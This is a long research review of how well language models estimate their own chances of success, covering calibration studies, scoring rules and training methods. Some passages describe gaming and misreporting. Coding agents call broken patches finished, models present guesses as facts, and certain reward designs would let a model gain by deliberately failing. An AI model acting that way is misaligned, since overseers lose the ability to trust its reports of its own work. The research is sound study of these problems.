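| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
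| University (out of 30) | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini's result on the drawings is the most striking. It recognised about one in twenty, and afterwards its estimate was further from the truth than before. Yet it ranked its individual guesses about as well as people did, with an AUROC of 0.74 against their 0.79. (That figure rests on fewer than 30 correct guesses, so it is imprecise.)

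The results for estimates made after the task are mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both quizzes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did in the trivia quiz. People's estimates improved on the drawings, and marginally in the university quiz, but in the trivia quiz they went from about right to too pessimistic. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Bittel reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations after the task. This description fits ChatGPT and Gemini much better than the Claude models.

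The difficulty of the quizzes also limits what they can show. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would get 11 out of 22 or 15 out of 30, which is about what people scored. Someone who is guessing can't tell which guesses are right, and in the university quiz nobody's AUROC was above 0.58. ChatGPT-4o's overestimate of its score is more informative, because it expected to get 23 out of 30 but did barely better than chance.

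These models are now old, and 100 conversations with one chatbot are less varied than 100 people, but the comparison is still useful. Across the five studies, the models' overall estimates were more accurate than people's slightly more than half the time. People may be better at noticing how a task went, but Barkan and colleagues found that some models became less overconfident after being told how their earlier attempts had turned out.

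### Asking a different question

If a model's estimate of its own success depends on how it is asked, a better question might make the estimate more accurate. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed a model ten multiple-choice science questions and asked only how many it could answer correctly. In a separate prompt, they asked it to answer them. The questions ranged from school to PhD level.

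They compared this with the usual method, in which a model answers a question and states its confidence together, and with a quiz format, in which it answers ten questions and then estimates its score. These are the calibration errors, in percentage points, averaged over nine combinations of subject and level:

| Model | Answer and confidence together | Ten answers, then an estimate | Estimate without answering |
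|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The paper reports a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o, but its averages for GPT-4o and Claude appear to be swapped, since its subject-by-subject results show reductions of 43% for GPT-4o and 58% for Claude. The quiz format is the fairer comparison because the model also has to give a score out of ten, and separating the estimate from the answers still helped all three models.

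Much of the gain came from lower estimates, as it did with bug-hunting. GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 48.5 to 16.1 on PhD-level chemistry, but Llama's rose from 1.4 to 17.1 on college biology, where it was right 90% of the time. Llama's and Claude's estimates also changed little with the difficulty of the questions, so a developer couldn't have used them to find the hard ones. GPT-4o's estimates changed more with difficulty.

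*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 kinds of task, from coding and mathematics to translation and moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with the effort the task had needed, its ability, how well it had understood, and three emotional qualities, such as pleasantness. The study treated a high effort rating as a prediction of failure.

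Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure at least as well as confidence did. For each model, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC on average (on a scale where 100 is perfect). Picking the best of seven after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat, but effort came out ahead too consistently for that to explain the whole gain. Effort ratings were also less optimistic. The emotional ratings added almost nothing.

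One possible reason is that models have learned to sound confident and have less of a habit to overcome when they rate effort. The effort ratings also seem to reflect more than the wording of the task, because larger models reported less effort on the same tasks. This is consistent with models having some knowledge of their own ability, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid calling it introspection.

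The models gave all those ratings after answering, too late to decide whether to attempt the task. In a further test on hard tasks, they first considered their confidence, effort or ability, and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, it got 32% right among the questions it answered. This rose to 35% when it first considered its confidence and 39% when it first considered effort. Gemini 3 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to at most 53.2%. Its ratings contained useful information, but it didn't act on them.

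Questions about effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning, while questions about ability or confidence worked best on tasks that mainly required recall. Failure was harder to predict on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks, and harder on subjective tasks than on those with a definite answer. This is discouraging for the running example, because forming a hypothesis takes reasoning and judging fiction is subjective.

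### Newer models and other kinds of work

Most of these results come from models that were no longer the best available by late 2026. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested several newer models on predicting and controlling how long they work, rather than on predicting whether they will succeed.

A model's predictions of its working time can look well calibrated by accident. On ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a program from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the task was. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its guesses looked good. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its guesses were about four times too long. Neither model was good at predicting how long a particular task would take. The later GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also mostly overestimated their working time.

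*NIBench* (2026), another recent benchmark, asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra whether brain-imaging data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undecided. Both were right 73.1% of the time. Claude's errors included 18 conclusions that were too certain and 11 that were too cautious, while GPT-6 Astra's included 7 that were too certain and 22 that were too cautious. Accuracy alone would not show a developer this difference. But the benchmark tested judgements about evidence, and a model that is cautious about brain scans may still be overconfident about its own work.

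No published test appears to show whether GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or their contemporaries can predict which individual tasks they will complete. Outside coding, most of the evidence concerns questions with short answers. Some researchers have begun to study other kinds of tasks. For example, *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) has models judge whether a customer-service agent did what the user wanted. Skipping a confirmation or taking an unrequested action counts as failure.

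There seem to be no measurements of how well models predict their own success at producing new hypotheses or persuasive fiction. Kaddour and colleagues point out that science often lacks a clear right answer and that calibration itself becomes hard to define on creative tasks. It can be defined if someone first specifies the outcome to predict. For example, a model could estimate the chance that most of 100 general readers will prefer its story to a particular human one, or that three out of five specialists will call its hypothesis new. The fiction test would take a few days, but finding out whether a hypothesis is true might take years, and several newer generations of the model could appear before anyone knew how good its forecasts had been.

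## Why models overrate and underrate themselves

Language models are overconfident about hard tasks, but some of the newest ones underestimate their general ability. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, coding agents predicted that they would solve far more tasks than they did. Recent models underestimated their scores on a broad index of ability when Variengien tested them.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a model estimates a 75% chance of success on every task, but succeeds on 90% of routine tasks and 35% of hard ones. If 80% of its tasks are routine, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 35% = 79%. It underestimates its overall success by 4 points and overestimates its success on hard tasks by 40 points. Benchmarks would mostly show the overconfidence, because designers favour hard tasks (a test that every model passes can't rank models).

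An index score also differs from a success rate, and a model need not derive one from the other. It could estimate a 70% chance of fixing a bug because the bug report looks easy, then describe its general standing based on text about AI in its training data, so the two answers may not agree.

Whether a model overrates or underrates itself on the same tasks can depend on what it is asked. Bhattacharyya and colleagues converted models' ratings of their confidence and effort into estimates of success. On standard tasks, the estimate from one Llama model's confidence ratings was 25 points too high, while the estimate from its effort ratings was 12 points too low. On hard tasks, the confidence-based estimates were 20 to 63 points too high for all twelve models, and each model's gap was wider than on standard tasks.

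Researchers have proposed several causes, which push in different directions and rest on very different evidence:

| Proposed cause | Direction of the error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that respond too little to difficulty | Too high on hard tasks, too low on easy ones | Shown by experiment |
| Tests that reward guessing | Too high | Incentive proved, effect on models conjectured |
| Preference training | Too high | Shown by experiment, in small models |
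| A chat format that marks an answer as the model's own | Too high, once an answer exists | Shown by experiment |
| Self-preference | Too high, once an answer exists | Supported by correlation, but fails to explain the coding results |
| Training text older than the model | Mostly too low, for overall ability | Conjectured |
| No memory of training episodes | Neither, but leaves other errors uncorrected | Conjectured |

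A report may also be wrong because the model has a reason to misstate its ability.

### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

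Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty and keep the kind of question the same. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess $\hat y$ and a margin of $r$ years, American life tables give the real probability:

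$$P = \sum_{i=\hat y - r}^{\hat y + r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of living to age $i$, given the age already reached, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age. This lets the researchers compare each stated probability with a known one, and not just with a single hit or miss.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

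### How much noise could explain

Michael and colleagues think the effect arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. This can happen to a forecaster with no bias at all. If you can't see clearly how hard a task is, the sensible thing is to stay close to your average success rate $m$. For tasks with a true chance of success $p$, your average estimate $c$ would then move only a fraction $k$ of the way from $m$ towards $p$:

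$$c = m + k(p - m), \qquad c - p = (1-k)(m-p).$$

The second expression, overconfidence, is positive on tasks harder than average, negative on easier ones, and zero over all tasks together. A forecaster like this could still be perfectly calibrated.

So noise can make a model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but it can't make the model overconfident on average. In LifeEval, the real probability rose by 82 points between the narrowest margin (one year) and the widest (20 years), while stated confidence rose by 46, which puts $k$ at about 0.56. The real probability averaged about 53%. With those values and no bias, the formula gives 19 points of overconfidence at one year and 17 points of underconfidence at 20 years, compared with measured figures of 25 and 12. On this rough calculation, weak sensitivity to difficulty accounts for most of the overconfidence on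 the hardest questions, and general optimism adds five or six points.

But that average combines two quite different groups of models:

| LifeEval | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Points of overconfidence added per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with real probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

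In the third row, 0 means confidence follows difficulty perfectly and 1 means it ignores difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 because its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed as the questions got harder. The reasoning models had almost no average bias and only a slight tilt. Noise alone could explain that tilt, but it can't explain why the chat models were 14 points too confident on average.

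A sceptic might object, with some justification, to calling even the tilt "noise". The question states the margin, so a model has the information to tell that a margin of one year is harder than one of twenty. It may be bad at turning an impression into a number, or it may repeat a familiar figure. The chat models gave a multiple of five 91% of the time, against 61% for the reasoning models. The reasoning models' advantage may also come from something other than reasoning, such as size, and any of the models could have read the life tables in training.

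Insensitive estimates also distort comparisons between models. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the claimed tendency of the least competent people to overrate themselves most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on questions about 37 programming languages and found that the weaker models overestimated themselves, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident. Much the same pattern would appear if every model gave the same estimate regardless of its ability, just as a fixed estimate would produce the falling overconfidence in Barkan and colleagues' tests. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave Variengien similar estimates of their index scores. If models share an estimate that is too low, it will be furthest off for the strongest one.

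### Tests that reward guessing

Many benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so it should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why models keep presenting guesses as facts after training meant to make them more truthful. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew.

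Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below a flawed answer. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the family of coding tests that the Barkan and Kaddour studies drew on. An agent that reports it couldn't fix a bug scores no better on SWE-bench than one that submits a broken patch and calls it finished.

The claim about scoring is proved mathematically, but it doesn't fully explain overconfidence. These benchmarks ignore stated confidence, so a model that guessed every time and added "I'm 30% sure" would lose no points. The incentive can explain why a model guesses instead of declining to answer, or attempts a task it will probably fail, but not why it gives an inflated probability, such as 90%, when someone asks for one. Kalai and colleagues also didn't change the scoring rules and retrain a model to measure the effect,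 so its size is unknown.

Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. At a threshold of 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper says 2, which is a slip). A model would then have something to gain from knowing its own chances.

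### Preference training

A model often gives well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options before developers turn it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues explain this by the first stage of training, which penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model put too much probability on some group of answers, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. Later stages train the model for other goals, and GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning.

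One of those later stages is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer $y_c$ above the rejected answer $y_r$ by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $R$ is the score and $x$ the prompt. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. Nothing in the formula compares an answer's confidence with its accuracy, so if confident answers tend to win, the language model learns to sound confident.

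In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked two models with seven or eight billion parameters to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The ratings were spread out before training and bunched near the top afterwards. They then gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 added and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the confident copy, even when the answer was bad.

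Finally, they retrained the reward model to reward high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. Language models trained with it were better calibrated. On maths word problems, one model's calibration error was 6.4 points lower than after ordinary preference training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. Because changing the reward model improved calibration, this is good evidence that preference training inflates stated confidence, at least in small models from 2024.

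In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities models assign to their own words, which can differ from the confidence they state. They put 22,267 factual questions to five models, each in its original version and its assistant version. The original versions each assigned a probability of 95% or more to between 38 and 104 wrong answers, and the assistant versions to between 560 and 2,061. The assistant versions also got fewer questions right, but only by about eight to eleven points, far too little to explain a tenfold rise in such errors.

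Asking again doesn't help much with these errors. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question, the assistant versions repeated the same false name in 68% of cases. A user could easily mistake that consistency for knowledge. In one model, limiting how strongly preference training could favour one answer over another cut these near-certain errors by up to 35%.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers some evidence about where in the network the inflation happens. It identifies a small set of components that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration a lot. Preference training may have created or strengthened these components, but this is conjecture, since the study covered only models that had already had their later training.

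### Whose answer is it?

A chat model reads a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts the user wrote and which parts the model wrote. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of this format from the effect of training. They gave exam questions to six models and measured confidence both from the probabilities of the answer options and by asking for a percentage. These are the average calibration errors:

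| Version and prompt | From option probabilities | Stated as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain text | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Assistant version, plain text | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Assistant version, chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Training did most of the damage and the chat format added a little. But the original models were already bad at stating a percentage, so later training can't take all the blame. (The percentages cover all four options for each question, three of them wrong, so a model that always said 100% would score 0.75.)

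Format seems to matter more than training for two of three models in Huang and colleagues' counts, although they also conclude that training matters more. The original version of Llama 3 8B made 18 near-certain errors, while the assistant version made 108 with a plain prompt and 637 in the chat format. Training therefore accounts for only about 15% of the rise, compared with about a third for Qwen3 8B and half for Mistral 7B. Worked examples in the plain prompts may explain some of the difference, but the chat format could matter more for factual questions than for exams.

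In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a proposed answer, in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely it was to be right. Models rated answers in their own turn higher, by an average of 18 points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points. Each question had four options, only one of which could be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ran from 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's, depending on how the researchers asked.

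The researchers call this ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having written an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. But the researchers had supplied the answers, including the wrong ones, so the bias came from the label and not from any work the model had done. Some prompts also used "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The experiment therefore shows that the presentation as a whole matters, but not how much of the effect comes from the turn and how much from the word "your".

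A developer can use this by pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This is easy to do and improved calibration, but as with asking for bugs, some of the gain may come just from lower estimates. Ownership bias also can't explain overconfidence before a task, when the model hasn't answered yet.

### Self-preference

Ownership bias is a difference in how a model rates identical text depending on whether the text is labelled as its own. Self-preference is a tendency to rate one's own output above equally good or better work by others, and it can occur without a label, perhaps because the style is familiar. Kaddour and colleagues cite earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that models recognise and favour their own text. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a study which found that models favoured their own answer even when it was objectively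 worse.

Researchers disagree about how models could favor their own writing, since Bai and colleagues found that models could rarely identify it. Models may not need to identify it if they prefer text that resembles what they would write. Gemini and DeepSeek models, acting as judges, preferred GPT-5.5's research questions to published ones. Self-preference in the strict sense can't explain their verdicts, because neither was judging its own writing, but a preference for machine-written text might.

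Self-preference does not seem to be the main reason coding agents overrate their patches, because two models that Kaddour and colleagues had review each other's work overrated those patches too. GPT-5.2-Codex gave Gemini's patches a 51% chance of success on average and Gemini gave GPT's 91%, both far above the models' success rates on the full set of tasks. GPT's patches were better than Gemini's, but probably not by as much as its ratings implied, so it may still have favoured its own work somewhat.

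The main experiment also suggests that self-preference doesn't explain the models' overconfidence, since it presented each patch to the reviewer as another agent's work. The models were also overconfident before anyone had written a patch. Self-preference could do more harm in fiction, where no failing test can show that a model is wrong to rate its own story above a better one.

### Old text and missing memories

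The causes described so far mostly make models overconfident. Variengien suspects that models rely on text about earlier systems. This could make them underrate themselves, but it could also make a small new model overrate itself if the text about AI in its training data mostly describes the best older models.

Researchers could test his conjecture directly by training two copies of a model and adding recent benchmark results for other systems to only one copy's training text. If he is right, that copy should rate itself higher than the other, even though their abilities are the same.

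Models seem to have no memory of their results in training, as Variengien noted, and the way reinforcement learning works could explain why. A program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make successful behaviour more likely. The score normally doesn't appear in the text the model reads, so a model can become much better at a kind of task without any record of how often it succeeded.

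A missing record of past performance leaves a model without the evidence that would correct its estimates, but doesn't itself push them up or down. This lack of evidence may also help explain why Blandfort and Pawar found no detectable improvement in self-knowledge among more capable models. In their test of whether models cave to pushback, some models rated themselves strong exactly where they failed, which neither noise nor general optimism would produce.

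Still, models probably retain some memory of their training. Lindsey describes models that called themselves risk-seeking after training on risky choices, so training can leave traces that a model can report. It is unknown whether success rates leave such traces. Yin and colleagues found that models could accurately repeat performance figures they had been given, but struggled to judge themselves from simulated users' feedback. Even a model that remembered its training might have trouble turning thousands of separate results into an estimate of what it can do.

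## Training a model to predict its own performance

Ordinary training leaves a model with no usable record of how often it succeeds, but a developer can make such a record and train the model on it. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) was an early example. The basic procedure is short:

1. Run the model on many tasks, several times each, under the conditions it will work in.
2. Grade every attempt. If the model solves a task in 6 of 20 attempts, the target for that task is 0.3.
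3. Show the model the task without the attempts, and train it to output the target.
4. Test it on kinds of task that it didn't see in step 3.

The model can write its prediction as a percentage, or a probe can read the prediction as a number from the model's activations. If step 3 includes a finished attempt as well as the task, the model learns to estimate its confidence after an attempt rather than before it.

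Grading answers is usually the part of this training that takes the most work. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues trained small open models to judge whether an answer was right, using up to 20,000 graded answers. Only about 1,000 were needed to beat simpler methods, such as asking the model for its confidence, and the gains slowed after about 5,000. A probe on the unchanged network did reasonably well on multiple-choice questions, but when models had to write their own answers, the researchers also had to adjust the network.

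They then tested what the models had learned by swapping the answers in the training data for wrong ones and keeping the original grades. A model trained on this data could learn which questions tend to get wrong answers, but not how to recognise a correct answer. It did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than a model trained on the original answers. Mistral 7B also learned to predict LLaMA-2 7B's correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B learned to predict its own.

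A model can be trained to predict a different model's performance. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes a training prompt with a model's name and a question, and the predictor must answer yes or no to whether the named model will answer the question correctly.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Training needs a penalty to minimise, and a badly chosen one teaches the model to exaggerate. Suppose a model has a true chance $p$ of solving a task and states a probability $q$. The Brier score charges it $(1-q)^2$ if it succeeds and $q^2$ if it fails, so the average penalty is

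$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is smallest when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance. A scoring rule with this property is called proper.

The plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome looks like a reasonable penalty but isn't proper. Its average is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p),$$

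which keeps falling as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model with a 60% chance would pay 0.48 on average for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration raises the penalty from 0.24 to 0.40.

The developer doesn't need to know $p$, the model's chance of succeeding at a task. Training on the result of a single attempt at each task pulls the model towards the same estimate as training on success rates from many attempts, but with more noise. However, a proper scoring rule doesn't give the model information it lacks, so a model that can't tell hard tasks from easy ones scores best by always stating its average success rate.

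### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, which encourages guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues described. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. With $y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives

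$$R = y - (q - y)^2.$$

A model might try to avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. The average reward shows why this doesn't pay:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that its answer is right, so it earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

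This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a right answer added one point, a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher on average by making a deliberate mistake than by answering honestly. A larger bonus for being right would lower that threshold, but no finite bonus would remove it.

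Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. Each cell gives accuracy, calibration error and AUROC:

| Version | Trained task | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
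| Original model | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate model judging its answers | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The combined reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by about one point and greatly improved calibration. It also improved AUROC, so the model wasn't just lowering its estimates. On the other datasets, the calibration error was 0.21, which is still large but about half the original model's. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the separate judge matched the combined reward on calibration in mathematics and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but it requires running a second large model.

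Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, the calibration error on the trained task rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinarily trained model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

These models stated their confidence after answering, but an agent deciding whether to start a task has to state it first. If the model forecasts success with probability $q$ and then attempts the task, the combined reward is $2q$ higher for success than for failure. That difference is 1.8 points after a forecast of 90% but only 0.2 after a forecast of 10%, which leaves the model little incentive to try. With the calibration penalty alone, the difference would be $2q - 1$, so a model that had forecast less than 50% would get a higher reward by failing. Developers training models to state confidence in advance should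 probably score the forecast and the attempt separately.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

A model trained to predict its own performance can score well without having learned to recognise its mistakes. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. They held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

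Before training, the models' stated percentages had almost no correlation with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04). After training, estimates from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. The change from asking the models to using a probe may account for some of the rise.

Yax and colleagues then compared the estimates with a different quantity, the consistency of the model's answers. If a question has $M$ options and the model gives option $j$ the probability $p_j$, consistency is

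$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

It is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly. The formula does not depend on which option is correct.

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). In arithmetic, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training data included easy addition and harder multiplication, so the test questions were much closer to the training data than the medical questions were. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also followed consistency more than accuracy. Across individual questions, confidence tended to resemble consistency more as distance from the training data increased.

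An example with four options shows how much this can matter:

| Situation | Correct option | Three wrong options | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| The model holds a firm false belief | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| The model is unsure | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.04 |

A predictor that tracks how consistently the model answers gives the same estimate for the question the model knows and the one it gets wrong 99% of the time because of a false belief. It also gives the false-belief question a higher estimate than the question the model is unsure about, even though the model is 40 times more likely to get the unsure one right. Yax and colleagues saw this on real medical questions, where the trained model gave high estimates for many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong option.

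The researchers' explanation is that a model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and it may have learned a false belief as firmly as a true one. The consistency of its answers is therefore the best general signal it has of whether they are correct. Models learned to use this signal early in training. Later they learned how accurate they actually were, but only on questions like those they had trained on, much as an outside observer would from watching them.

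Consistency is still useful, since capable models are usually consistent because they are right. The risk is greater for open-ended work, which this study didn't cover. A model that proposes the same familiar mechanism every time it sees a puzzle about a disease is very consistent, but an expert looking for a new hypothesis would always reject it. Similarly, a model writing fiction can reuse one small-town plot thousands of times. A developer who wants good forecasts for hypotheses would need graded hypotheses in the training data, preferably from the same field.

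### Training on many questions about behaviour

Models can also describe themselves in ways other than predicting success. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* presents a benchmark with nine types of question, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer, how often its code would contain a certain feature, and how likely it is to answer correctly. For the last type, the prompt normally reveals the correct answer and the model estimates how often its own answer would match, so this isn't quite the same as confidence in advance.

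A model whose answers rarely change could get a high raw score by always predicting no change. The benchmark therefore measures skill, which is the model's raw score minus the score of a simple rule based only on the model's overall behaviour. Among 18 models, the highest average skill was 0.147, where 0 means no better than the rule.

Strong models made odd mistakes when predicting their own answers. After the researchers added a misleading fact to a maths problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten, but both had predicted no change. On a question about stereotypes, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same option five times out of five, which was wrong according to the answer key. When making its prediction, the model could see the key and wrote that it might lean towards that option, yet it estimated a 60% chance of matching the key.

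The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train three open-weight models on questions built from about 100 public datasets, excluding the benchmark's sources. Average skill rose in all three. Training on one type of question often improved performance on other types, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates correct answers, did not reliably improve performance on other types. Training on data from longer conversations helped two of the models on the benchmark and hurt the third.

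In 7 of 12 training runs with GPT-OSS-20B, the sample from the start of training shows the model using up its token allowance before giving an answer. Most of the rise in reward in those runs came from learning to answer in the required format rather than from better self-knowledge.

The researchers don't claim that the models learned to introspect. In one test, they trained Llama and Qwen to predict how often edits would change a model's answer, then had each predict both itself and the other. Qwen could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself. On the same task, however, Qwen and GPT-OSS did show an advantage for self-prediction. A model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself, as in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment two years earlier.

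### When training changes the behaviour

A model that trains on its own record may no longer match that record afterwards. Blandfort and Pawar, whose other experiments found mostly generic self-reports, fine-tuned four models on their measured behaviour. They showed each model a few sample questions and asked how many out of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The target was the rate they had measured. They then calculated how strongly each model leaned towards saying "yes" regardless of what the question meant, a habit that varies a lot between models. The table gives results for 40 categories of question that they had left out of training:

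| Model | Self-prediction before training | After, against new behaviour | After, against old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

The first three columns of figures are correlations. Every model became better at predicting itself, but every model's behaviour also changed, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama.

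Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes how it behaved before training. Qwen is a better example of this than Llama, which they name as the main case, because Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour more closely, although it was trained on its old behaviour. Perhaps Llama's behaviour moved towards its predictions, since both depend on the same weights. Blandfort and Pawar also say that models whose behaviour changed less came closer to the training target. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek, whose behaviour changed least, matched the target worst.

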